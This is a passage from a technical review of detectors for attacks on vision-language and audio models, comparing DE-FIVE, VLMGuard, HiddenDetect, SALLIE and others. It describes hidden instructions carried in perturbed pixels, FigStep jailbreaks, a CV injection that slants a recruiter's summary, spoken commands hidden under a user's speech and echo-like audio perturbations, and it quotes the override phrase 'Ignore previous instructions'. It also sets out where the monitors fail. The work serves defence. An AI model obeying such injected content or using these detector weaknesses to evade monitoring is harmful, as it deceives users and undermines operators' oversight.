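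CIDER, which compares an image's vectors before and after denoising, shows a similar drop. It classified 83% of images correctly in Fares and colleagues' test on LLaVA, but its AUROC on hidden instructions was 0.61 in Du and colleagues' test. Accuracy and AUROC are different measures, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Even so, a detector that finds images altered to make a model misdescribe them may not find hidden instructions.

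### DE-FIVE: comparing an image with known attacks

Zhong and colleagues designed DE-FIVE to detect both hidden instructions and jailbreak images. It measures how the encoder's vectors change when most of the image is covered, and checks whether the change resembles the one that known attacks produce.

The detector first makes $t=50$ copies of the image and masks a random 99% of each. It runs every copy through the encoder, averages the results and subtracts the vector for the original image:

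$$r(x)=\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}E\big(C_i(x)\big)-E(x),$$

where $C_i$ is the $i$-th random mask. Zhong and colleagues describe the first term as an average, but their printed formula leaves out the division by $t$. Anyone implementing the method should put it back, since otherwise the masked copies count fifty times as much as the original.

The operator does the same for $k=32$ malicious images and averages the results into a reference vector. The score for a new image is its cosine similarity to that reference:

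$$r_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}r\big(x_j^{\text{mal}}\big),\qquad S_{\text{emb}}(x)=\cos\big(r(x),\,r_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that the encoder returned only three numbers and the detector made three masked copies. A suspicious image has the vector $(2,1,0)$ and its masked copies have $(1,2,1)$, $(2,2,0)$ and $(0,2,2)$. The copies average $(1,2,1)$, so $r=(1,2,1)-(2,1,0)=(-1,1,1)$. If the reference vector is $(-1,2,1)$, then

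$$S_{\text{emb}}=\frac{(-1)(-1)+(1)(2)+(1)(1)}{\sqrt3\,\sqrt6}\approx 0.94.$$

A clean image with the vector $(1,1,1)$ and a masked average of $(2,2,1)$ gives $r=(1,1,0)$ and a score of $1/(\sqrt2\sqrt6)\approx 0.29$. A threshold of 0.6 would separate the two.

Zhong and colleagues explain the method by stability, meaning that a photograph's content survives masking while a perturbation does not. But very little content survives when 99% of the image is covered. If the masks cover whole patches, each copy shows about 6 of the 576 patches in a 336-pixel square, and all fifty copies together show about 40% of them. The average is then probably close to the encoder's response to an almost blank picture. In that case, $r(x)$ mostly measures where the image lies relative to a blank one, and the detector works by recognising a region of the encoder's space where known attacks gather. The detector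 would still be useful, but the choice of malicious examples would matter more than the stability explanation suggests.

### The frequency score

DE-FIVE adds a second score that needs only the file. A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes in brightness (low frequencies) to fine detail (high frequencies). Let $M(u,v)$ be the strength of the pattern at frequency $(u,v)$. The detector compares the energy outside a small circle of low frequencies, $\mathcal L$, with the energy inside it:

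$$H_{\text{HL}}=\frac{\sum_{(u,v)\notin\mathcal L}M(u,v)^2}{\sum_{(u,v)\in\mathcal L}M(u,v)^2+\epsilon}.$$

The tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The circle has a radius of 8, so in a 336-pixel image it contains about 200 of the 112,896 frequencies. The other measure describes how evenly the strength is spread:

$$q(u,v)=\frac{M(u,v)}{\sum M},\qquad H_{\text{sur}}=\sum_{u,v}q(u,v)\log q(u,v).$$

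The frequency score is the average of the two, and a weight $\alpha$ combines it with the embedding score:

$$S_{\text{freq}}=\tfrac12\,(H_{\text{HL}}+H_{\text{sur}}),\qquad S=\alpha S_{\text{freq}}+(1-\alpha)S_{\text{emb}}.$$

$H_{\text{sur}}$ is closer to zero for concentrated spectra, although Zhong and colleagues write that it is closer to zero for spread-out ones. It is $\log\frac14\approx-1.39$ when four frequencies have equal strength and 0 when one frequency has all the strength. Shifting energy from low to high frequencies therefore usually raises $H_{\text{HL}}$ and lowers $H_{\text{sur}}$, so the two changes partly cancel when the detector adds the terms.

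The scores also have different ranges. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, but for a 336-pixel image $H_{\text{sur}}$ can be as low as $-\log 112{,}896\approx-11.6$. To continue the example with invented frequency scores, let the suspicious image have −4.7 and the clean one −4.9. With $\alpha=0.2$, the combined scores are

$$0.2(-4.7)+0.8(0.94)\approx-0.19\quad\text{and}\quad 0.2(-4.9)+0.8(0.29)\approx-0.75.$$

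Both are negative, so the operator needs a different threshold from the one for $S_{\text{emb}}$ alone. The influence of frequency depends on how much each score varies from image to image as well as on the weight of 0.2, so it isn't necessarily a fifth of the total. This variation can change with the kind of pictures a service receives. Putting both scores on a common scale before mixing them would make the weight easier to interpret and reuse.

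### How well DE-FIVE works

For hidden instructions, Zhong and colleagues followed Du and colleagues' design, but tested on all 25 clean photographs and 300 perturbed images. For jailbreaks, they used 200 clean images and 200 malicious ones made with Qi and colleagues' method. On LLaVA-1.6, DE-FIVE reached an average AUROC of 0.954 on hidden instructions and 0.952 on jailbreaks. On Phi-3, the figures were 0.949 and 0.960. Of the five kinds of steering, the hardest to detect was formality on LLaVA-1.6 (0.933) and sentiment on Phi-3 (0.904).

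Their results for the separate parts on LLaVA-1.6 show where the performance comes from.

| Score used | Hidden instructions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| $H_{\text{HL}}$ alone | 0.667 | 0.650 |
| $H_{\text{sur}}$ alone | 0.832 | 0.843 |
| Both frequency measures | 0.865 | 0.873 |
| Embedding score, 32 malicious examples | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| Embedding score, 64 malicious examples | 0.947 | 0.950 |
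| Combined, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.950 | 0.952 |
| Combined, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.954 | 0.930 |

The embedding score accounts for most of the detector's performance. With 64 malicious examples, it performs almost as well alone as the full detector does with 32, so an operator who can collect more examples may not need the frequency score. The frequency score is still useful when the operator can't read the encoder's output, because it reaches 0.865 using only the image file, which is better than JailGuard or MirrorCheck did on these attacks.

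Zhong and colleagues tried nine mixing weights and reported the best one for each attack, 0.2 for hidden instructions and 0.1 for jailbreaks. Choosing a setting using the same results that will be used to judge the detector makes it look better than it is. The effect seems small here, since a weight of 0.1 for both attacks would have lowered the hidden-instruction figure by only 0.004. A weight of 0.2 for both would have lowered the jailbreak figure more, to 0.930, which is about what the embedding score achieves alone. An operator can't know in advance which attack a deployed monitor will face, so the monitor has to use one weight for everything, and the operator should choose that weight using images kept out of the final test.

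A larger uncertainty is how well DE-FIVE detects attacks unlike its reference examples. The paper doesn't test it with malicious examples from one kind of attack and test images from another. An operator could easily run such a test by building the reference vector from jailbreak images and measuring how well it detects hidden instructions.

DE-FIVE needs no training, but it adds computation. Each image takes 51 passes through the encoder, one for the original and 50 for the masked copies. The operator needs to run these passes only once per image.

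### VLMGuard and the comparison with baselines

The closest competitor in those tests was VLMGuard, which Du and colleagues built to learn from unlabelled traffic. It is a hidden-state monitor. For each prompt and image, it takes the language model's activation $f$ at the last input token. It then finds the directions $v_1,\dots,v_k$ along which the activations of a large batch of prompts vary most, and scores each prompt by how far it lies from the average $\mu$ in those directions:

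$$\kappa=\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\lambda_j\,\langle f-\mu,\,v_j\rangle^2,$$

where $\lambda_j$ is larger for directions with more variation. The detector treats prompts above a threshold as malicious and the rest as harmless, and trains a small network to tell the two groups apart. No one has to label the batch, although Du and colleagues did use one additional clean image and its malicious versions to choose the threshold, the layer and the number of directions.

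The method assumes that attacks stand out. In the main test on hidden instructions, only 1% of the 800 unlabelled prompts were malicious. If those prompts lie a distance $D$ from the rest in one direction, they add roughly $0.01D^2$ to the variance in that direction. For the direction to rank first, this added variance must exceed $\sigma^2$, the variance of harmless prompts in their most variable direction, so $D$ must be greater than about $10\sigma$. Using several directions relaxes the requirement, because the attack's direction need not rank first. But attacks may stand out less on a service whose ordinary traffic is very varied.

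In Du and colleagues' tests, VLMGuard's average AUROC on hidden instructions was 0.929 on LLaVA-1.6 and 0.921 on Phi-3. On jailbreaks it was 0.943 and 0.957, respectively. With a single malicious prompt in the unlabelled batch, it still reached 0.890 on LLaVA-1.6. When the malicious part of the batch contained only images that change the answer's language, the classifier detected jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.917. This is direct evidence that the signal carries over from one kind of attack to another. Such evidence is still lacking for DE-FIVE. Du and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks are easier to detect because both the typed request and the image are malicious.

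DE-FIVE's lead over VLMGuard is uncertain. The lead is 0.025 on hidden instructions with LLaVA-1.6, while VLMGuard's own average has a margin of ±0.026 over five runs. The two detectors were also probably tested on different images. Zhong and colleagues state that they ran every baseline on their own test set but, as with perplexity, they very probably copied the figures for MirrorCheck, JailGuard and VLMGuard from Du and colleagues' smaller test. The figures match almost digit for digit, and two of them have a pair of digits swapped (73.47 became 73.74, and 93.46 became 94.36).

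DE-FIVE and VLMGuard appear to perform similarly on these attacks. DE-FIVE has a practical advantage because it needs only the vision encoder, so an operator can stop an image before the language model processes it. VLMGuard suits an operator who has plenty of traffic but no collection of malicious images.

### Measuring how noisy an image looks to CLIP

An operator without malicious examples can instead learn how a public encoder represents clean images and flag images whose representations differ. One such detector, from *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (Krakover, Levi and colleagues, 2026), uses CLIP to compare each image with ten sentences about tampering, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels".

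The detector measures these ten similarities on 200 clean images. It rescales each one to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and finds the direction $w$ in which the clean images differ most. For a new image with rescaled similarities $\tilde u_1,\dots,\tilde u_{10}$, the score is

$$s=\sum_{j=1}^{10}w_j\,\tilde u_j.$$

A direction in the encoder's output along which clean pictures already vary, for instance from smooth to grainy, can help detect an attack that pushes pictures in the same direction. However, a clean but grainy photograph may also get a high score. The sign of such a direction is arbitrary, so the operator must decide which end of the scale counts as suspicious.

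Krakover and colleagues tested the detector on seven standard attacks against four image classifiers. None of the classifiers was CLIP, and the detector did not use any of them. Its average AUROC was 0.925 on Wide-ResNet, 0.933 on ResNet34, 0.925 on DeiT-Small and 0.850 on ConvNeXt-Tiny. Perturbations made for other networks can therefore still detectably change CLIP's vectors, which is encouraging for operators who want to run a public encoder beside a closed model. Checking an image takes about 9 milliseconds.

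The averages combine very good results with poor ones. For five of the attacks, whose perturbations look like noise, the AUROC was at least 0.936 in 19 of 20 combinations of attack and classifier. For the other two, CW and DeepFool, it ranged from 0.63 to 0.86. Krakover and colleagues found that these two change pixels mainly along the edges of objects, so their perturbations look less like noise. Both attacks also search for the smallest change that fools the classifier, which leaves less to detect.

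Much of the signal in the noisy attacks can be detected without a neural network. On FGSM attacks, a simple estimate of pixel noise matched CLIP's AUROC of 0.996 when the target was Wide-ResNet and beat CLIP when the target was ResNet34. On CW and DeepFool, the noise estimate was no better than chance. CLIP therefore adds most when the perturbation is subtle, though the detector is also least reliable in those cases.

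The method is called zero-shot because nothing in it is fitted to attacked images, but Krakover and colleagues picked its sentences by hand according to how well they separated attacked images from clean ones. "An image with noise" separated them well and "A noisy image" hardly did, so CLIP is evidently responding to more than the meaning of the sentence. An operator with a different encoder would have to choose the sentences again, which would require some attacked images.

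### Profiling the response to ordinary words

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, use sentences that have nothing to do with tampering. Their detector compares an image with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. If $z$ is the image's vector and the rows of $Z$ are the vectors for the prompts, all scaled to length 1, the profile is the list of 70 cosines

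$$s=Zz.$$

A picture of a ship should score high on prompts about boats and fairly high on prompts about water. A perturbation that makes CLIP label the ship as a frog may raise the image's similarity to prompts about frogs without raising its similarity to the other prompts that real frog pictures normally match.

The detector condenses the profile into 43 numbers. Twenty-eight describe the seven categories, with four statistics for each. Others measure how far the profile is from those of clean training images, and how much it changes when the software slightly shifts, blurs or recolours the picture. A further group checks whether related prompts get similar scores. The software links each prompt to its nearest neighbours in meaning, with strength $A_{ij}$, and computes

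$$E_G=\frac12\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(s_i-s_j)^2,$$

which is large when linked prompts disagree. A small network trained on clean and attacked images turns the 43 numbers into a score. As printed, one of the 43 is the length of a vector already scaled to length 1, so it is always 1 and tells the network nothing.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested five attacks on three versions of CLIP and three image datasets. When they trained and tested their detector on the same attack, the AUROC was between 0.910 and 0.9995. When they trained it only on PGD, a standard gradient attack, and tested it on the other four, the AUROC was between 0.901 and 0.998, even for an attack that warps the image instead of adding noise to it. On CW, which Krakover and colleagues' detector had trouble detecting, the AUROC ranged from 0.904 to 0.987, though the two detectors were tested with different target models. The attackers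 in these tests did not try to evade the detector.

The stability measurements contributed most. In one experiment, the detector reached an AUROC of 0.947 with the category statistics alone, 0.978 with the stability measurements added, and 0.987 with the full set. The stability measurements also account for most of the running time. The detector takes about 29 milliseconds per image with three modified copies and 13 without them, compared with 6 for a simple check of CLIP's confidence in its label.

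On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, that simple check beat the full detector in 6 of 15 combinations of attack and model. On the other two sets it did much worse, with an AUROC as low as 0.58, so an operator could not rely on it without knowing what kind of pictures to expect.

### Attacks on a classifier and hidden instructions

Both detectors were tested on attacks that make a classifier choose the wrong label. Such an attack must change what the picture appears to show, for example from a ship to a frog. A hidden instruction is meant to keep the picture recognizable as a ship and change only how the language model writes about it. A response profile built from words for animals, vehicles and food may therefore look normal.

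Zhang and colleagues' measurements on LLaVA suggest that a hidden instruction can change an image's vectors only a little more than compression, blur and similar harmless changes do. The average similarity to the clean original was 0.335 for images perturbed to carry an instruction and 0.414 for harmlessly modified copies. Two unrelated photographs had an average similarity of 0.230.

On the other hand, hidden instructions may need larger pixel changes. Zhang and colleagues and Du and colleagues allowed changes of up to 32/255 per value, whereas the fixed-limit attacks on classifiers used about 8/255 to 10/255. Krakover and colleagues' detector responds partly to noise, so it could detect hidden instructions more easily than the attacks it has been tested on. Neither effect is large enough to show whether the two detectors would catch hidden instructions. That requires testing them on images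 containing such instructions, which neither paper did.

The table gives AUROC unless it states otherwise. The results come from different images and attacks, so they do not rank the detectors.

| Detector | Signal | Access needed | Data needed | Attacks tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | An image's vectors differ from those of its modified copies | The encoder | Clean and perturbed images to choose modifications and a threshold | Hidden instructions | Average similarity 0.860 (clean) and 0.605 (perturbed) on MiniGPT-4; 0.452 and 0.396 on LLaVA |
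| JailGuard | Answers differ between modified copies | Several queries to the model | Known attacks to choose modifications | Jailbreaks and injections | 82.9% accuracy on images; 0.67 on hidden instructions on LLaVA-1.6 |
| MirrorCheck | An image redrawn from the caption differs from the original | The model's caption, an image generator and a separate encoder | Clean and attacked images to set a threshold | Misdescribed pictures; hidden instructions | 67% to 99% accuracy on misdescribed pictures; 0.72 on hidden instructions on LLaVA-1.6 |
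| DE-FIVE | Vectors resemble those of known attacks; unusual frequencies | The encoder and the file | 32 malicious images | Hidden instructions; jailbreaks | 0.954 and 0.952 on LLaVA-1.6 |
| VLMGuard | Unusual activation at the last input token | The language model's activations | 600 to 800 unlabelled prompts, about 1% malicious | Hidden instructions; jailbreaks | 0.929 and 0.943 on LLaVA-1.6 |
| CLIP with tampering prompts | Similarity to ten sentences about noise and tampering | The file and a public CLIP model | 200 clean images; attacked images to choose the sentences | Seven attacks on image classifiers | Averages of 0.850 to 0.933 |
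| Response profile | Unusual pattern of similarity to 70 general prompts | The CLIP model under attack | Clean and attacked images to train a small network | Five attacks on CLIP as a classifier | 0.910 to 0.9995; 0.901 to 0.998 on attacks absent from training |

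## Detecting attacks from the language model's hidden states

Whether a picture is dangerous can depend on the question that comes with it. In FigStep, a jailbreak that writes the forbidden request in the picture, the typed text only asks the model to fill in a numbered list. The list's heading, which names a crime, is in the picture. A monitor of the typed text therefore scores an ordinary request, and a monitor of the encoder's output scores the picture without the question. The two are first combined inside the language model, so a hidden-state monitor is the earliest one that can score the whole request.

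Most of these monitors read the hidden state at the last token of the input, the only position that can draw on the whole input. This state is available before the model starts writing its answer. An operator who hosts the model has to compute these hidden states anyway, so reading them usually adds little computation.

### HiddenDetect and the refusal signal

*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a harmful request leaves signs of refusal in a model's middle layers, even if the model goes on to comply. To measure those signs, Jiang and colleagues build a list of refusal words. They begin with words that recur in refusals when the model answers harmful requests about images, such as "sorry" and "cannot". The model's last step multiplies a hidden state by a matrix $W$ to score every word in the vocabulary. To find more refusal words, they apply $W$ to the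 hidden states of every layer, take the five highest-scoring words at each one, and add any that relate to refusal. They repeat this until few new words turn up. The published list has 20 entries, including "illegal", "dangerous" and "warning".

The refusal vector $r$ has one entry for each word in the vocabulary, 1 for words on the list and 0 for all others. If $h^{(\ell)}$ is the last token's hidden state at layer $\ell$, the refusal signal there is

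$$F_\ell=\cos\big(Wh^{(\ell)},\,r\big).$$

Suppose the vocabulary were only "sorry", "illegal", "blue" and "seven", so that $r=(1,1,0,0)$. A layer that scores the words $(3,2,1,0)$ has a refusal signal of $5/(\sqrt{14}\sqrt2)\approx0.94$, while one that scores them $(0,1,3,2)$ has a signal of about 0.19.

Some layers separate harmful from harmless requests better than others. To find them, Jiang and colleagues run six harmful and six harmless prompts and calculate the gap between the two groups' average signals at each layer. They take the gap at the last layer as a baseline, and monitor the range from the first layer that exceeds it to the last one that does. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6, that range is layers 16 to 29. The score is the area under the signal across the range:

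$$s=\sum_{\ell=16}^{28}\frac{F_\ell+F_{\ell+1}}{2}.$$

The monitor flags any input whose score exceeds a threshold. The score's performance depends heavily on which layers it uses. On FigStep images, a simplified version of the score had an AUROC of 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502, about chance, with all layers except the chosen ones.

The table gives the AUROC of the full method by type of attack.

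| Test set | How the harmful request arrives | LLaVA-1.6 | CogVLM | Qwen-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | Typed | 0.868 | 0.834 | 0.762 |
| FigTxt | Typed, with requests taken from FigStep | 0.976 | 0.962 | 0.866 |
| MM-SafetyBench | Mostly through generated pictures, pictures of words, or both | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.910 |
| FigImg | Through FigStep's pictures of text | 0.846 | 0.823 | 0.764 |

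None of these test sets contains optimised perturbations, so the results apply only to pictures whose harmful content a person could see or read. They do not show how well the method would work on images with altered pixels.

Jiang and colleagues also found that the refusal signal was weaker and peaked later in jailbreaks than in direct requests, and peaked later still when the jailbreak included a generated image. The later it peaked, the more often the attack succeeded. A refusal-based monitor therefore has the least signal to detect in the most effective attacks.

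### Why other tests gave lower scores

In *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025), HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.577 on FigStep and 0.827 on MM-SafetyBench, again using a LLaVA model. The two papers used somewhat different harmless images, which may explain part of the drop. Either way, an operator should not expect HiddenDetect's published AUROC to hold on other data.

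Hua and colleagues also showed how easy this kind of test can be. The harmless examples all come from MM-Vet, a set of ordinary questions about pictures, and the attacks come from elsewhere. They built a detector using 414 MM-Vet examples and no attacks. It scored each new input by how far its hidden state lay from those of the examples, and reached an AUROC of 0.994. Because the detector had no information about harm, a high score on this test may show only that the attacks look unlike MM-Vet. Detectors of this kind also tend to flag unfamiliar harmless inputs, which a real service receives all the time.

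To avoid that, Hua and colleagues compare each input with known attacks as well as with harmless examples. A small trained network condenses the hidden state into a shorter vector $z$, and the score is

$$s=\big\|z-z^{\text{harmless}}_{(k)}\big\|-\big\|z-z^{\text{attack}}_{(k)}\big\|,$$

where $z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest stored example of each kind and $k$ is 50. A harmless input of a new kind may lie far from both groups, in which case the two distances largely cancel.

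### The jailbreak-related shift

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how an image changes a model's hidden states by comparing those for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. The three groups were clearly separate. The direction of greatest variation separated harmless from harmful requests, and the direction of second-greatest variation separated refusals from jailbreaks. Many of the jailbroken answers also contained legal or ethical warnings.

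Wei and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks with images succeed because the model fails to start a refusal, even though it still represents the request as harmful. If so, a monitor would do better to look for the representation of harm than for signs of refusal, since a successful attack can suppress the refusal and leave that representation intact. However, their harmless and harmful examples come from different datasets, so some of the separation between them may reflect style.

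To isolate the image's contribution to a jailbreak, they take the centre of the jailbroken group, $\mu_{\text{jail}}$, and the centre of the refused group, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$, at each layer. The jailbreak direction is the unit vector from the refused centre to the jailbroken one:

$$d=\frac{\mu_{\text{jail}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\|\mu_{\text{jail}}-\mu_{\text{ref}}\|}.$$

They then run the model on the text $T$ with the image $I$ and again without it. The difference between the two hidden states is the change that the image causes, and its projection onto $d$ is the jailbreak-related shift:

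$$\Delta h=h(I,T)-h(\varnothing,T),\qquad s=\Delta h^{\top}d,\qquad \tilde s=\frac{s}{\|\Delta h\|}.$$

The normalised value $\tilde s$ is the cosine between the image's effect and the jailbreak direction.

For an example in two dimensions, put the refused centre at $(1,1)$ and the jailbroken centre at $(4,5)$. The difference is $(3,4)$, which has length 5, so $d=(0.6,0.8)$. Suppose a harmful request has the hidden state $(1,2)$ without its picture and $(4,3)$ with it. Then $\Delta h=(3,1)$ and

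$$s=3(0.6)+1(0.8)=2.6,\qquad \tilde s=\frac{2.6}{\sqrt{10}}\approx0.82.$$

A holiday photograph might move the state of a harmless question slightly further, by $(3,-2)$, but the shift would be only $1.8-1.6=0.2$ and the normalised value about 0.06.

Real values are smaller because hidden states have many more dimensions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically around $1/\sqrt{4096}\approx0.016$. Wei and colleagues found values above 0.3 for most jailbreaks and below 0.1 for most harmless inputs. The shift was also larger when the picture had more harmful content. When the researchers covered generated pictures with more and more noise, both the shift and the attack success rate fell.

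In the middle and deep layers, projection onto $d$ separated jailbreaks from refusals with an AUROC above 0.85. This figure is not comparable with HiddenDetect's, because both groups here are harmful requests. An operator needs to tell attacks from harmless inputs, and would have to measure the false-positive rate on harmless inputs separately.

### Removing the shift

Wei and colleagues used the measurement mainly for a defence. When $\tilde s$ exceeds 0.2, they subtract the component along $d$ before the model begins its answer:

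$$\hat h=h-s\,d.$$

In the example, this turns $(4,3)$ into $(4,3)-2.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(2.44,0.92)$. The rest of the picture's effect, $(1.44,-1.08)$, is perpendicular to $d$, so it is unchanged and the model can still use what the picture shows.

They estimated the direction from 50 jailbroken and 50 refused examples in HADES, a set of harmful requests with matching pictures. The table gives attack success rates on the other HADES examples before and after they removed the direction.

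| Attack | LLaVA-1.5 | ShareGPT4V | InternVL-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful typed request, with a generated picture and words | 84.9% → 12.4% | 71.7% → 2.1% | 31.7% → 6.1% |
| Harmless typed text, with the harm only in the picture | 67.0% → 35.3% | 66.8% → 9.2% | 67.7% → 3.6% |
| Picture with a part optimised on LLaVA-1.5 | 76.1% → 11.3% | 58.2% → 2.6% | 31.4% → 7.6% |

A control experiment on LLaVA-1.5 supports the choice of direction. Subtracting an equally large component along a random direction left the success rate at 84.2%. Adding the jailbreak direction to requests the model had refused made it comply with 68% to 80% of them, compared with at most 1.6% for a random direction.

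The last row of the table is weaker evidence about perturbations than it appears. The pictures in that row combine an optimised part with the same kinds of generated picture and words as in the first row. On all three models, they succeeded no more often than the pictures without an optimised part. Their success is probably due mostly to the visible content, so the row mainly confirms that the defence handles visible content.

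A test with an attacker who knew the defence has a similar weakness. Wei and colleagues optimised part of the picture against the defended LLaVA-1.5, which raised the attack's success rate on 100 examples from 12% to at most 14%. But the optimised part had not helped much against the undefended model either, where 79% of attempts succeeded with it and about 85% succeeded with similar pictures that lacked it. A more effective attack might do better against the defence.

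Removal lowered scores on ordinary questions only slightly. LLaVA-1.5's scores did not change on two of three standard benchmarks and fell by half a point on the third. Qwen3-VL-8B's score fell by 1.5 points on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, so removal sometimes affects harmless inputs too. The method needs two additional passes over the input and does not defend against jailbreaks that don't use an image.

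In an April 2026 test, *Seeing No Evil* (Li, Ren and Zhu, 2026) found that monitoring attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, detected only a limited share of optimised images.

### Injections that give the model nothing to refuse

Refusal is a reasonable signal for jailbreaks because they ask for something the model should refuse, but many injections don't. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a CV with a hidden instruction stating that the applicant is highly recommended for interview. A recruiter who asks for a summary gets a flattering one. Nothing in that exchange calls for words such as "illegal" or "sorry", so there is no obvious reason for its HiddenDetect score to be high.

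Measuring the jailbreak-related shift would probably miss this attack too. The shift's direction runs between two groups of harmful requests, and a slanted summary belongs to neither. The model would answer the recruiter's question even without the image, so the attack has no refusal to overcome. The measured shift may therefore be close to zero, as it is for other harmless inputs. Nobody appears to have tested this.

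The closest test of HiddenDetect used injections in visible text. In *SALLIE*, Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) set HiddenDetect's threshold to flag at most 0.1% of harmless inputs in a validation set. At that threshold, HiddenDetect missed 89% of the injections from VPI-Bench, the set of attacks on computer-using agents, and 97% of the injections from Astra, which Azov et al. had turned into pictures of text.

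These figures seem to confirm the mismatch, but HiddenDetect also missed all 200 FigStep jailbreaks in the same test. The strict threshold could explain much of that. If the scores of attacks and harmless inputs follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.846, HiddenDetect's own figure for FigStep pictures, corresponds to a gap of $\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(0.846)\approx1.44$ standard deviations. A false-positive rate of 0.1% puts the threshold 3.09 standard deviations above the harmless average, so the detector would catch

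$$\Phi(1.44-3.09)\approx5\%$$

of attacks. The results therefore cannot show how much of the failure on injections comes from the choice of refusal as a signal.

### Learning from examples of injections

Azov and colleagues' own detector, SALLIE, compares each new input with stored examples instead of relying on refusal. It stores the hidden states of about 45,000 harmless inputs and 20,000 malicious ones, which include both jailbreaks and injections. At several layers, it finds the stored examples nearest to the new input and calculates the share that are malicious, then averages these shares across the layers.

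SALLIE's results on 646 image attacks and 460 harmless images varied widely between models. On Phi-3.5-Vision, it caught every attack but flagged 11% of the harmless images. With settings chosen jointly for two models and only the threshold fitted to Phi-3.5, it missed 16 attacks and flagged no harmless images. On Gemma 3, it caught 99% of the VPI-Bench injections but none of the 140 from Astra, a failure that testing only on VPI-Bench would have missed. On SmolVLM2, a smaller model, it missed 72% of all the attacks.

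A high score can also come from something other than the malicious instruction. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) placed banners with injected instructions on screenshots of web pages and trained a simple classifier on the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The classifier separated those screenshots from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.998. They then replaced the banners' words but kept the position, font and colour, and did not retrain the classifier.

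| Content of the banner | AUROC against clean screens | AUROC of the malicious banner against this one |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish of the same length | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction, such as a real web page might show | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| No text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The classifier could not tell malicious instructions from gibberish (AUROC 0.489, with a margin of about 0.16 either way). It was somewhat better at telling them from harmless instructions, so it may have picked up some meaning, but it seems to have learned mostly to detect a banner with text. The test used only 20 browsing sessions and one model, but it suggests that a detector with an AUROC of 0.998 could still flag every cookie notice.

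Li, Fan and Zhuang also trained a classifier on injections in the page's text and in tool output, then tested it on the banners. Its AUROC was 0.512. Classifiers trained and tested on a single kind of text injection reached only 0.705 and 0.771, so the one tested on banners may have learned little that could transfer. The low score could also mean that text and image injections leave different internal traces.

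*PVDetector* (2026) replaces the concept of refusal with that of violating the policy of an agent built for a particular purpose. This concept suits injections better because an instruction can violate such a policy without being harmful in itself. In tests on two vision-language models, the detector caught every command written into an image, but the commands included phrases such as "Ignore previous instructions", which are much more conspicuous than a hint that an applicant deserves an interview.

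All these injections used visible writing. The best evidence on injections through optimised perturbations is still Du and colleagues' 2024 tests of VLMGuard, which also does not depend on refusal. Nobody appears to have tested a hidden-state detector from 2025 or 2026 on injections of this kind.

VLMGuard also offers some support for the idea that different attacks leave a common trace, since a version trained only on language-changing images also detected jailbreaks. But both kinds of image contained optimised perturbations, so the detector may have responded to the altered pixels, much as the screenshot classifier responded to any banner with text. An operator could check by testing the detector on images with equally large perturbations optimised to leave the model's answer unchanged. If the detector flags those as often as the attacks, it is detecting tampering and may miss an injection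 written in plain letters.

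## Detecting altered audio

An image arrives all at once, but a recording can last an hour, and an attacker needs to alter only part of it. Chen and colleagues altered 15 seconds of longer clips to make Gemma-3n, a small model from Google, claim that it could not hear the audio. This worked 97% of the time in one-minute clips and 58% in ten-minute clips. Altering 30 seconds of a ten-minute clip, 5% of its length, raised the rate to 89%. A monitor that averages over the whole recording would dilute such a passage, so it should score short windows separately. But more windows mean more chances of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of clean 15-second windows, and its errors are independent, it will flag

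$$1-0.99^{40}\approx33\%$$

of clean ten-minute recordings.

Human hearing also hides some changes, because a loud sound masks quieter ones at nearby frequencies. Some earlier attacks on speech recognisers used this masking to hide their perturbations. Simple filtering can remove such perturbations, so Chen and colleagues made theirs resemble room echo instead. Ordinary recordings also contain echo, so a detector can't treat echo itself as suspicious. On a standard measure of speech quality that runs to about 4.5, their altered speech scored 3.16, while the better of two methods that add noise scored 2.23. They scored their altered speech against an echoing copy of the original, so the 3.16 measures how closely it resembles a natural recording made in a room rather than the original.

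Speech can also be data and a command at once. In a recorded meeting, "send the figures to Anna" is something to summarise, but it is an order when the user says it. *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026) exploited this ambiguity by playing spoken commands over a user's speech. Several of the 11 agents tested were vulnerable, and attacks on Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded 69% of the time on average. A defence that separates the voices and checks them for consistency worked better than warning prompts but raised more false alarms when many people were talking.

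### When the transcript does not match what the model took in

An operator who checks a transcript from a second model assumes that both models interpret the audio the same way. *SoundBreak* (2026) tested this indirectly, by attacking models that handle text, vision and sound and measuring how the altered audio affected Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. An attack on the encoder's output raised Whisper's word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number spoken) by 0.959, almost one additional error per spoken word. Attacks on the model's attention or hidden states raised it by only 0.036 to 0.100.

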